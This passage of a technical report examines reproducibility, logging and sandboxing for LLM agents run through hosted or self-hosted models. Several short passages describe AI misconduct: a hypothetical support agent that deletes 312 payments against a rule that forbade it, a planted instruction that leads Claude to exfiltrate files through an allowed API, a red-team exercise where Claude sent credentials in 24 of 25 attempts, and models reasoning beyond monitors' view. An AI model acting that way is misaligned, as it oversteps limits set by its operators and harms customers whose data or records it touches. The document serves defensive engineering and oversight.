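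Models run mostly on GPUs, chips that split a long sum among many small cores and then combine the parts. Replies vary mainly because the number of requests in a batch changes how the GPU splits these sums. Cores also finish in an unpredictable order, which is a common explanation, but the lab showed that this is not the main cause, since a GPU that repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave exactly the same result each time. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of batch size with a row of four numbers. When the batch holds one request, the GPU splits the row between two cores to avoid leaving some idle, and computes (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). When the batch holds four requests, each core has enough work and adds a whole row from left to right. The two totals can differ in their last digits, and a customer can't control the batch size because it depends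 on how busy the server is.

To measure the effect, the lab sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero. It got 80 different replies of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the replies matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The lab then replaced the standard kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU, with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical.

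Both birthplaces are correct, and most of these differences are harmless. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *DETENT*, gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B at three levels of server load. The wording changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33, and accuracy stayed at about 94%. A deployer who looks at average scores may never notice these changes, but they matter to an engineer trying to reproduce one particular wrong refund.

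A self-hoster can get repeatable replies by sending one request at a time. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that a local model with a fixed seed (the number that starts the random choices) replayed exactly under these conditions. But if the ticket agent failed while the server was handling thirty tickets at once, running the failed ticket alone changes the order of the additions, so the engineer may get a repeatable reply that doesn't contain the failure.

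### What determinism costs

A deployer who wants to reproduce production failures therefore has to use a deterministic engine in production, which slows every request. In the Thinking Machines test, a standard vLLM server finished 1,000 short replies in 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, about 62% longer than the standard server.

The developers of the SGLang engine soon reduced the average slowdown to about 34%, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*. They recommended the mode mainly for debugging. This suits finding faults in an engine, but an engineer who turns the mode on after an incident has the problem just described, because the incident happened in normal mode.

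The 34% figure came from a small model on one GPU, and the slowdown can be much larger. Xin and colleagues ran larger models on four GPUs and found that SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long per token as its normal mode. A single deterministic request can also slow down every other request in its batch. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran eleven requests together on SGLang at 931 tokens per second. When one of them required a deterministic reply, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415.

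The LLM-42 system limits the extra computation to requests that must be reproducible. The server generates their tokens in the normal fast way, then recomputes them in fixed-size blocks so that the additions always happen in the same order. If a token differs, the server discards it and everything after it, then continues from the corrected point. More than half of the requests needed no correction, because a rounding difference rarely changes the chosen token. When one request in eleven was deterministic, the server produced 911 tokens per second. A support company could use this only for runs that issue refunds, but it would have to cover every step of those runs, since the refund depends on all the earlier steps.

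CoRun, a system by Zhao and colleagues, keeps the fast kernels and holds the batch size constant instead. It fills empty slots in each batch with padding and processes each new prompt alone. On three large models, it produced 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. However, when only one request is active, most of the computation goes to padding, and with more than 64 slots in the batch, CoRun was slower than vLLM's mode. It would suit an overnight regression run better than a support desk with little traffic.

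Detent (Xin et al., November 2026) has the smallest reported slowdown when every request must be deterministic. Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but the engine switches between kernels, or changes their settings, according to the batch. Detent analyses the engine's selection rules, finds the few values through which the batch affects the selection, and fixes those values. It fixed six for Llama 3.1 70B and nine for Qwen3-30B-A3B. With these values tuned to the expected traffic, replies took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as on the standard engine, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the engines' own deterministic modes.

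Detent's speed depends on that tuning. In the worst case, processing long documents took 4.17 times as long with settings tuned for short chats as with settings tuned for long documents. Changing the settings can also change the replies, so a deployer has to record the settings with everything else it pins. Even so, if Detent works as well in ordinary use as it did in testing, a delay of 4% to 17% would be easy to accept for an agent that moves money.

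### Where deterministic modes fail

vLLM's *Batch Invariance* guide still describes the engine's deterministic mode as a beta feature. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested vLLM's mode and SGLang's in September on two small models. They compared the raw scores for every possible next token and counted a match only if every bit was the same. They varied four things: which requests shared the batch, how the engine divided a long prompt, whether it read a piece of text as a prompt or wrote it as a reply, and whether it reused stored results from an earlier request. The back end in the table is the program that computes attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones.

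| Model | Engine and back end | Batch | Prompt division | Read or written | Stored results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | vLLM, FlashAttention 3 or Triton | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SGLang, Triton | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | vLLM, FlashAttention 3 | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
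| Gemma 3 4B | vLLM, Triton | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | SGLang, Triton | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |

The "read or written" column matters most for agents. A model writes its reply one token at a time, and the server normally stores the intermediate results for the next turn. If the server has restarted or cleared those results to free memory, it must reread the model's earlier replies as part of the prompt, many tokens at once. The same happens when an engineer resumes a failed run halfway through from a log. On SGLang with the Triton back end, this rereading changed the scores in 381 of 384 comparisons, even for Llama.

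These mismatches are mostly too small to change the chosen token, and Qin and colleagues say they are not necessarily bugs. vLLM guarantees only that the batch won't affect the result, and Gemma is not on its list of tested models. Still, a deployer should run such tests on its own model and back end before relying on a deterministic mode. Qin and colleagues also built Vosti, an engine with a computer-checked proof that its results are deterministic. It passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven Llama and Gemma models, but is slower than both the standard engines and SGLang's deterministic mode.

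Deployers who prefer a temperature above zero can fix the seed for each request in SGLang. However, Xin and colleagues found that seeded replies changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used a different sampling method.

The number of GPUs can also change the result. Large models don't fit on one GPU, so engines divide each matrix among several, and each GPU computes part of every sum. A sum of eight terms is split into two groups of four on two GPUs and four groups of two on four GPUs. This changes the rounding, even if every kernel is batch-invariant. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) solves this by combining the terms in the same tree of pairs for any number of GPUs.

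Without such kernels, a company that runs its agent on four GPUs may get different replies when it investigates a failure on a machine with one. CoRun's guarantee also doesn't cover changes in hardware, kernel version or numerical format. To reproduce a failure from March, an engineer therefore needs the weights and engine version the agent used in March, and the same type and number of GPUs.

### From one reply to a whole run

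An agent that takes many steps has many chances to diverge. Suppose that on a rerun each step has a probability *p* of producing a different action, and that the steps are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* steps differs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each step of a rerun has an independent 1% chance of diverging from the original run, the chance of at least one divergence is 39.5% over 50 steps (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) and about 87% over 200. Keeping that chance below 5% over 50 steps requires a per-step chance of about 0.1%.

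The steps in a real run affect one another, and some are more uncertain than others. Most have one obvious next action, so most of the risk of divergence comes from a few close decisions. A short run with one close decision may therefore diverge more often than a long run with none. A different action may also leave the result unchanged, as when the ticket agent looks up the customer before the payment instead of after it.

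Whether a rerun counts as reproducing a failed run depends on whether the engineer compares only the agent's decisions or also its tool calls. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026), an IBM study, analysed 2,957 agent runs on invented financial tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 handled each of 50 faulty data records three times. It reached the same decision every time on 84% of the records, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. For a trade with a negative price, all three runs decided to quarantine the record, but only one called the tool that alerts a person, a difference that comparing decisions alone would miss.

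The same study ran two open-weight models locally, at temperature zero with a fixed seed, eight times per case. Qwen 2.5 7B repeated its sequence of tools on 94% of the data records and GPT-OSS 20B on 74%, so a local model can still vary under these settings. Both were more consistent than Claude, even though eight runs give more chances for a mismatch than Claude's three. But the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of hosting, because the models differ and Claude ran at its default temperature.

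### Recording and replaying a run

Even a deterministic model can act differently if its surroundings have changed. Suppose the ticket agent refunded the wrong payment on Monday, and an engineer reruns the ticket on Wednesday. By then the database contains the refund, the customer may have written again, and a 30-day deadline may have passed. The agent may now do the right thing, and the engineer won't learn why it made the mistake on Monday. If the tools are live, the agent may also send a second refund.

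A faithful replay therefore has to supply what the agent received the first time: every tool result and web page, the date and time, any random numbers, and the order in which simultaneous calls finished. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes SymTrace, a tool that saves such exchanges for teams of agents, along with their order and how they depend on one another.

Khatchadourian distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay, in which the tools return saved or simulated answers. Saved answers don't cover requests that the agent didn't make in the original run, such as looking up a different customer. The engineer must decide in advance whether such a request should stop the replay, return an error or query a copy of the database from the time of the original run.

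Engineers can avoid most of this by replaying the model's outputs as well. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) describe a system that saves the input and output of every model call, tool call and routing decision. In a full replay, every output comes from the record, so the run repeats exactly without calling the model. In what they call cut-point replay, the engineer runs selected parts live with new code and takes the rest from the record.

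In one of their examples, a user asks a trading agent for a sale worth about $1,000, but the model passes 1,000 to the trading tool as the number of shares, and the tool sells about $190,000 worth. The engineer adds a limit to the tool. To test the limit, Chronicle replays the model's mistaken request and runs the new tool on it. The test passes only if the tool now blocks the sale, and the company can repeat the test after every later change to the code.

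Chawla and Koul tried this on six recorded failures. The tests failed on all six original tools and passed on all six repaired ones. The researchers then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, and the tests caught every change that let the recorded unsafe action through again. A simpler method, which also took the tool's answer from the record, caught none of these because it never ran the changed code.

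This is good evidence that the mechanism works, but it doesn't show that Chronicle can handle a complicated agent. Each of the six runs had only three steps and used a simulated model. Chronicle doesn't yet record parallel tool calls, and it can miss clock or database reads that the code makes outside the recorded points. The overhead should rarely be an obstacle, since recording took 23 microseconds and at most 1.44 kilobytes per call.

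A deployer can replay a failed run without owning the model. A company that uses Claude or GPT-6 through an API and runs its own harness can save the model's replies and replay them a year later, even if the provider has retired the model. Good recording is enough for failures that a deployer can fix in its tools or harness, although the control view treats replay as a benefit of self-hosting.

Self-hosting matters when the engineer needs to change the model's input. If the engineer rewrites the system prompt, the saved replies no longer apply and the model has to run again. The engineer may also want to change one earlier tool result to see what the model would have done. With open weights, the engineer can edit any part of the text, including the model's reasoning, and continue from there. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that the API checks whether anything before a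 block of reasoning has changed since the model wrote it, and may reject the request if so. Through the API, the engineer can still rerun the whole task from the beginning, but may not be able to change one step and keep the reasoning that followed.

### Whether providers offer deterministic serving

No large provider whose documentation covers the question guarantees identical replies over time. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide says that a fixed seed gives "(mostly) deterministic" results, and the company warns elsewhere that replies can differ even when the seed, settings and backend code all match. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through Azure, says such variation is "not uncommon". OpenAI may also be phasing out the seed option. A user on its forum pointed out in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* that OpenAI has marked the option as deprecated in its older interface and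 left it out of the newer one.

Google Cloud promises only a "best effort" to return the same response to repeated requests with the same seed. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, says that consecutive requests with the same seed will produce the same tokens, though model updates may change them. That might help an engineer rerun a failure within the hour, but not when a complaint arrives a month later. Anthropic's newest API version no longer accepts a temperature setting.

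At least one small company advertises a deterministic inference API, which the large ones don't. Bilarna's directory page *Logital AI* lists the API, but the listing is an advertisement and isn't evidence of how well the service works.

Providers can make hosted models deterministic by running batch-invariant kernels, as easily as a self-hoster can. They probably don't because they earn more by filling their servers with whichever requests arrive. If methods such as Detent make determinism cheap, providers could sell it as an option, and self-hosting would lose part of this advantage. Customers would still depend on the provider to keep the same model, engine and hardware available.

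### What a reproducible failure is good for

The most direct benefit of reproducibility is easier diagnosis. An engineer who can reproduce a failure at will can change one thing at a time, such as a tool result or a line of the prompt, and see which change prevents it. If the inference engine's output varies from run to run, the failure may disappear by chance.

The same problem affects tests of a new prompt. Suppose the ticket agent mishandles a certain ticket in 2% of runs on a hosted model. Even if the new prompt had no effect, there would be about a 13% chance that 100 reruns would all succeed. The engineer would need 149 successful reruns to bring that chance below 5%. On a deterministic engine that reproduces the failure, one run with each prompt shows whether the change affects this ticket.

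However, one successful run is weaker evidence than it seems. Any edit to the prompt slightly changes the numbers the model computes, so even a meaningless edit might change a close decision and make the failure disappear. The engineer still has to try the new prompt on many similar tickets.

Auditors can also use reproducible runs. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, argues that nobody can audit a very large model by reading it, so an auditor can only check that the claimed inputs produce the claimed outputs. Hatta is writing about how developers build models, but the argument also applies to a single reply. If a bank says that an approved model wrote a decision, an auditor with the same weights, engine and hardware can rerun the request and compare every token, which customers of a hosted model cannot do.

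Reproducibility, like consistency, does not make an agent correct. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine can be deterministic by their definition and still compute something other than what the model's design specifies.

Reproducing a run also does not show what the agent will do with a slightly different input. In the Feynman test, batch-invariant kernels made all 1,000 replies identical, but the model's two candidates for the 103rd token were still so close in probability that rounding could reverse their order. A company that runs each test ticket once on a deterministic engine will see steady results and may not notice how many depend on such near-ties. A customer who writes "charged twice" instead of "billed twice" could get a different outcome. The regression suite therefore needs several wordings of each ticket. Where the engine returns log probabilities, the deployer can also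 look for steps where the two most likely tokens were nearly tied.

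## What can a deployer record locally that a provider does not show?

A deployer that runs its own harness can record everything it sends to a model and everything that comes back, wherever the model runs. Providers withhold the model's full reasoning, nearly everything that happens inside the model and the serving stack, and often token probabilities. An investigator can probably trace most agent accidents without this information, but some questions can't be answered well unless the deployer can self-host the model.

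### What any deployer can log

The harness passes every message between the model and the tools, so it can save each one. For the ticket agent, a full log would contain the ticket, the whole request to the model, the reply, every tool call and its result, every human approval, the time of each event and the version of each part.

Relying on a provider to store conversations can leave gaps in that log. A harness can send only the newest message and an ID for the previous reply, and let the provider supply the rest of the conversation. If the harness logs only its own requests, the log will contain only short messages and IDs. OpenAI stores replies in its Responses API for at least 30 days by default, so an investigator who looks up an ID three months later may find nothing. Google offers a similar arrangement, with storage on unless the customer turns it off, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini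 Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. Deployers can avoid the gap by saving every reply as it arrives.

Memory that a provider keeps between sessions is harder to log. Mozilla.ai complains in *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In* that developers can't easily search, edit or export this memory. If the ticket agent acted on information stored from another customer's ticket, the investigator might not be able to find out.

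When the provider runs the harness as well as the model, the main record of the session is on the provider's servers. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a beta feature that exports records of an agent's steps to a service the customer chooses. In November 2026 Anthropic began a private beta in which customers run the harness, sandboxes and session database of its Managed Agents themselves, while the model stays with Anthropic or a cloud company. Vonk (2026), who had read the documentation but not tried the product, writes in *Self-hosted Managed Agents* that every prompt and tool result still leaves the customer's network, but the session history stays in the customer's own database. If it works as described, customers can keep their own session history without running a model.

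### Reasoning that customers cannot read

Most leading models write out their reasoning before they answer or call a tool, and this can be the longest part of the output. In a sample response from OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning. The customer pays for all 1,186 tokens but doesn't see the reasoning.

OpenAI gives customers an encrypted copy of a model's reasoning, which they can send back with the next request, and a summary if they ask for one. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes nearly the same arrangement. Anthropic's newest models return no readable reasoning by default. Customers can turn on a summary, but according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a different model writes it and no display setting returns the original text. Anthropic says this prevents misuse. Anthropic may also refuse a request that tries to make the model repeat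 its reasoning in the answer, and it fully encrypts passages that its safety systems redact.

A log on the deployer's disk can contain reasoning that the deployer can't read. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the session files that Claude Code had saved locally and finding a 600-character encrypted signature with no text.

The encrypted copy of a model's reasoning is of little use to an investigator. Only the model that wrote it and certain other models can use it, and copies from some models work only in the same customer account or a linked one. For example, only Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 can read Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning. Once Anthropic retires both models, a company's saved copies may be unusable.

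Open-weight models don't have this restriction. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text* notes that gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, gives full access to its reasoning. A third-party host can also pass on the full text, so deployers who want it need an open-weight model but not necessarily their own machines. They have to turn on logging before an accident, because the engine may return the reasoning without saving it.

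### Probabilities, activations and engine state

Logprobs show how close the model came to doing something else. If the model gave a 97% probability to the token that began a deletion, it will probably delete records again on similar tickets, whereas at 51% the same ticket might have ended differently on another run. Customers can't get logprobs for GPT-6 Astra, and in July 2025 Microsoft listed them as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models on its Azure service. A self-hoster can save them for every token. Keeping the 20 most likely candidates at each step takes about 160 bytes per token, or 8 megabytes for a 50,000-token run.

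Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes for each token. Researchers use them to look for signs of what a model represents internally, such as whether an instruction applies. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, each producing 8,192 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, that comes to 1.3 megabytes per token and about 66 gigabytes for the same run, while the text takes about 200 kilobytes. Saving the exact tokens and recomputing the activations later takes much less storage, and gives nearly the same numbers if the deployer has kept the same weights. Interpreting activations is still research work, so a support company is unlikely to get much from them.

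A self-hoster can also record the engine's state, including its settings, the other requests in the batch and any hardware errors. These details matter mostly to engineers who suspect a server fault or want to reproduce a run exactly.

### How long providers keep records

Customers can't rely on a provider's copy to fill gaps in their own logs. The table gives the default retention periods from OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation and Google's *Data logging and sharing*.

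| Service | What the provider keeps | For how long by default |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Responses API | Replies | At least 30 days |
| OpenAI, Conversations and Agents APIs | Session data | Until the customer deletes it |
| OpenAI, most APIs | Logs for detecting abuse | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic API, most models | No prompts or replies | Not applicable |
| Anthropic API, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 series | Prompts and replies | 30 days |
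| Anthropic, Managed Agents hosted by Anthropic | Session transcripts | Until the customer deletes them |
| Google, Gemini API with logging on | Requests and replies, for the customer's use | Up to 55 days |

Retention periods can be longer or shorter than the default. Anthropic may keep conversations for up to two years if its safety systems flag them, and OpenAI may keep its abuse logs longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm. Google lets customers shorten the period to as little as seven days, or save chosen logs in a dataset with no time limit. Files can also be deleted sooner than messages. If an agent writes a file in a container that OpenAI runs, OpenAI deletes the file when the container expires.

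### An agent deletes the wrong records

Suppose a customer complains that the company charged them $49 twice. Instead of marking one payment as a duplicate, the ticket agent deletes all 312 payments of $49 made that day. The system prompt prohibited deleting records, but the database tool accepted the query. The table lists the questions an investigator would ask and where to find the answers, assuming the company runs its own harness and saves everything it can.

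| Question | With a hosted model | With a self-hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Which payments disappeared, and when? | Database log | Database log |
| Which ticket and which step led to the deletion? | Harness log | Harness log |
| Did the ticket or a tool result contain a planted instruction? | Harness log | Harness log |
| Did a person approve the query? | Harness log | Harness log |
| Did the model receive the rule against deletion? | Harness log, except for text that the provider added or condensed | Engine log of the exact tokens |
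| Which model and software wrote the query? | Model name in the harness log; the provider has the rest | Manifest and engine log |
| What did the model write before it acted? | Summary of the reasoning, if available and switched on | Full reasoning text |
| How close was it to doing something else? | Logprobs if the provider returns them, otherwise many reruns | Logprobs for every token |
| Was the server faulty? | The provider's incident reports, if any | Engine and hardware logs |

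The answers to the first four questions don't depend on who runs the model, and they are enough for the most important repair. The harness log shows that the tool carried out a deletion forbidden only by an instruction. An engineer can prevent a repeat by removing the agent's permission to delete, whether the cause was a misreading, a planted instruction or a bad server.

The later questions matter when the company wants to know whether the same mistake could happen elsewhere. If the model's reasoning was that the rule doesn't apply because a duplicate isn't a real record, the engineer can reword the rule and look for similar loopholes. A summary might omit that step. If the rule came early in a long conversation that the provider later condensed and encrypted, the investigator can't check whether the condensed version kept it.

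A deployer can even have trouble telling which model wrote the query. Vonk found that when a safety classifier declines a request in the self-hosted version of Managed Agents, another Claude model may answer instead if Anthropic serves the model directly. That model may be less capable, and nothing alerts the deployer to the switch. An investigator can find the switch in the session record, though probably after the damage is done. Deployers can turn the fallback off.

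### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Logging will be a legal requirement for some agents. *Article 12* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, but an ordinary support agent probably would not count.

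Under the Act, a "provider" is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under their own name. A company that builds a high-risk agent on GPT-6 for its own use can therefore be both the provider and the deployer of that agent. Article 19 (reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal) requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months. Deployers must also keep them for at least six months and monitor the system, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Other laws, especially those on personal data, can change the period.

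These duties don't apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI delayed them shortly before they were due to begin, and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). *Article 113* now gives two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, listed in Annex I

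The Commission may limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 for some of those products where other EU law gives equal protection. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex gives it until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones. That power does not cover deployers' duties under Article 26.

These dates and minimum periods apply wherever the model runs. The Act's scope depends on where the companies are and where people use the output, according to the copy published by ETO, a technology-policy research project. A company in Paris has the same duties whether its model runs on its own premises or in Virginia. Using an open-weight model does not remove these duties either, because the Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover high-risk ones.

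Hosting affects which logs a company has to keep, because Articles 19 and 26 cover only logs under its control. A self-hoster controls its engine's logs, so any that the system generates automatically may fall under the duty. A customer of a hosted model controls its own harness's logs but not the provider's. It can't leave this record-keeping to the provider, because the default retention periods of 30 and 55 days are well short of the required six months.

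The Act doesn't require logs to include reasoning text, logprobs or activations. It specifies log contents in detail only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where logs must cover times of use, the reference database, matching inputs and the people who checked the results. A well-kept harness log can probably meet the general logging requirement. Companies that build high-risk systems must agree in writing with their model supplier on the technical access they need to comply, which gives customers of hosted models a reason to ask for more access.

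### Whether complete logs make an agent more reliable

A log helps only if a person reads it or a program acts on it. If the ticket agent handles 1,000 tickets a week and a reviewer needs three minutes for each run, reading them all takes 50 hours. If the reviewer reads 50 at random and the agent makes a certain mistake on five tickets a week, the chance of seeing at least one of those mistakes is about 23%. A program can check all 1,000 runs for a deletion, a refund above $100 or a query that changes more than one customer's record, and it can prevent the harm if it checks before the tool acts. These checks don't require access to the model.

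Some failures also leave little trace in a log of software events, and running the model locally doesn't change that. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions is not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. In the deletion case, the log might show that a supervisor approved the query at 4:58 pm. It wouldn't show that the supervisor had approved 200 others that afternoon without reading them, unless it also recorded how long each approval took.

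Complete logs can also create risks, because they contain customers' addresses, payment details and any passwords that appear in a tool result. The intruder at NEAR AI took agents' logs, among other things. A self-hoster avoids leaving a second copy with a provider but has to protect its own. A harness can replace each card number with a code before it writes the log. If it always uses the same code for the same card, an investigator can still follow a payment without seeing the number.

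An agent with enough permissions can also damage the log. If the ticket agent's log is in the database where it deleted the payments, a badly written query could delete the log too. One protection is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before it. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. But an agent that can rewrite the whole file can recompute every hash, so the company also has to copy the latest hash regularly to a place where the agent can't write. Keeping the log itself there is better still. With a hosted model, the company can also check its log against the provider's copy for as long as that copy lasts, unless the agent has a key that can delete stored sessions.

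A model's written reasoning does not fully explain its behavior. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

No published study appears to measure how much faster engineers diagnose an agent's faults when they have access to the model. The nearest evidence comes from Anthropic, which was slow to trace its serving faults and the Claude Code bug even though it controls its own models. Full access doesn't guarantee a quick diagnosis, but these faults were unusually difficult, and outsiders might never have found the causes.

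Researchers could test this directly with fairly little effort by planting known faults in copies of the ticket agent: a wrong rule in the prompt, a broken tool, a faulty chat template, an engine bug and a ticket that the model tends to misread. They would give some engineers only the harness log and others the full reasoning, logprobs and a copy of the model to rerun, then measure how long each group took and how often it named the wrong cause. The extra access should make little difference for the prompt and tool faults, and more for the other three. A deployer could then estimate how much the extra access would help by looking at which kinds of fault its own agent has had.

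## Does isolation from the network depend on owning the model?

Most isolation does not depend on owning the model. A deployer can keep an agent's tools off the network while a provider runs the model elsewhere. Only a full air gap requires the model to run inside the isolated environment, and even then the deployer does not have to own it, because Google now supplies a closed model to disconnected sites.

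### How a sandbox works

A sandbox restricts what an agent can do, whatever the model outputs. The alternative is to ask a person before each risky step, but users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission requests and paid less attention the more requests they saw, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. A sandbox cut the number of requests by 84%, because the agent could work freely inside it.

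Suppose the support company lets its ticket agent write and run small programs, for example to compare a customer's invoices. File permissions determine which files those programs can read, change or delete. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can open a folder as read-only, as read-write, or as read-write without deletion. Default settings can be looser than a deployer expects. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that Claude Code's sandbox is off until someone turns it on. Once on, the sandbox limits a command's changes to a few folders, but by default the command can still read most of the machine, including files that hold passwords. The sandbox covers only shell commands, so Claude Code's own tools for reading and editing files follow separate rules.

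A container or virtual machine isolates the programs more strongly. A container gives them their own view of files and processes but usually shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the rest of the machine. A virtual machine takes longer to start but has its own kernel, so a program that takes over that kernel must still break out of the virtual machine. Anthropic runs code from its chat website in containers that it discards after each session. It runs Cowork's code in a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user has chosen.

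A proxy, a program that relays network traffic, can limit where the programs connect by blocking any address that isn't on a list of allowed destinations. The ticket agent might need only the payment database and an email service. But once an address is on the list, a program can use it for anything the service there permits. Anthropic learned this when a planted instruction led Claude to send a user's files out through Anthropic's own API, which the list had to include. The ticket agent could send data out through the email service in a similar way, unless its email tool also restricts who can receive messages.

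Short-lived credentials limit what the agent can do at the addresses it reaches. The company could issue a token (a temporary password) that expires after ten minutes and lets the agent read payments and mark duplicates but not delete anything. This token would have stopped the agent that deleted 312 payments. Keeping the credential outside the sandbox and having a proxy attach it to approved requests is safer still, because the agent never receives the credential and so can't leak it.

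These limits also work against harmful instructions that appear legitimate. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude instructions that included sending credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from Claude's own user, Anthropic concluded that only file and network limits would have prevented this.

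### Which accidents each layer prevents

Unlike these layers, an air gap also cuts the connection to a model provider. The table shows each layer alone, on the assumption that it works.

| Accident | File permissions | Container or virtual machine | Allowed destinations | Short-lived credentials | Air gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program deletes files outside its folder | Prevent | Prevents | No effect | No effect | No effect |
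| The agent deletes payments in its database | No effect | No effect | No effect | Prevent, if they exclude deletion | No effect inside the gap |
| The agent refunds the wrong customer | No effect | No effect | No effect | Limit, if they cap refunds | Delays, until someone carries the refund out |
| Customer data goes to a stranger | Limit what the agent can read | Limits what the agent can read | Limit where data can go | Limit what the agent can fetch | Prevents over the network |
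| The agent breaks into another company's system | No effect | No effect | Prevent, unless the system is listed | No effect | Prevents |
| The agent damages another of the company's own systems | No effect | No effect | Prevent, unless the system is listed | Limit | No effect, if the system is inside the gap |

An air gap therefore protects best against accidents that hurt outsiders. It does little to protect the company's own records, because an agent needs access to records to work on them. Anthropic accepts the same limit in Cowork, where Claude could still damage anything in the folder the user has shared.

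A deployer can get most of an air gap's protection for outsiders without one by blocking network access for the agent's tools and the programs it runs, while keeping the harness connected to the model. Anthropic offers this option even for Claude Code sessions on its own servers, according to its guide *Configure cloud environments*.

### A local sandbox with a remote model

An agent's tools can run in an isolated environment in Paris while the model runs in Virginia, as long as the harness can reach both.

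Anthropic has moved its Managed Agents service towards this arrangement in stages. It first ran everything itself. From May 2026 customers could provide the sandboxes, while Anthropic kept the harness and the session history, as KIberblick's *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* (2026) sets out. In the private beta that began on 12 November, customers run those parts too. The announcement, Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026), stresses that agents now work unattended on companies' code and internal systems, so some customers want the whole service in their own environment. This is how the parts divide, according to Anthropic's announcement and Vonk's reading of the documentation:

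| Part | Where it runs or goes |
|---|---|
| Server and harness | Customer |
| Workers that run commands and edit files | Customer |
| Credentials | Customer; Anthropic holds none |
| Session history | Customer's database, until the customer deletes it |
| Prompts | Leave the network for the model's host |
| Results of tool calls, such as file contents, command output and web pages | Leave the network for the model's host |
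| Codes identifying the session, agent and environment | Leave if requests go directly to Anthropic; customers cannot turn them off |
| Model | Anthropic, Amazon, Google or Microsoft |

Customers can restrict each environment's network access to a list of addresses. For an agent that repairs failed software builds, Anthropic suggests the list might contain only the code archive and the site that supplies packages. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* that customers who host the sandbox enforce the list in their own firewall, so they are responsible for any mistakes in it. The proxy that keeps credentials out of the sandbox also covers only certain tools and supported API calls, and she advises checking any other service before the agent goes live.

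The list doesn't limit what the harness sends to the model, so the model's host still receives any customer file the ticket agent opens. Replacing names and card numbers with codes, as in the logs, would reduce this exposure, but the agent might then miss a misspelt name.

The connection to the model exposes data but adds little to what the agent can do. In Managed Agents, the harness calls the model from outside the sandbox, so the agent's programs don't need a connection to the provider. A damaging command must still run through a tool on the customer's side, where the customer's limits apply.

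This weakens the control view's argument about accidents. Moving the model inside the network would not stop the agent from deleting a payment that its credentials let it delete. It would keep customers' data away from the provider, and the agent could keep working if the connection failed or a government ordered the model withdrawn.

### Closed models in disconnected sites

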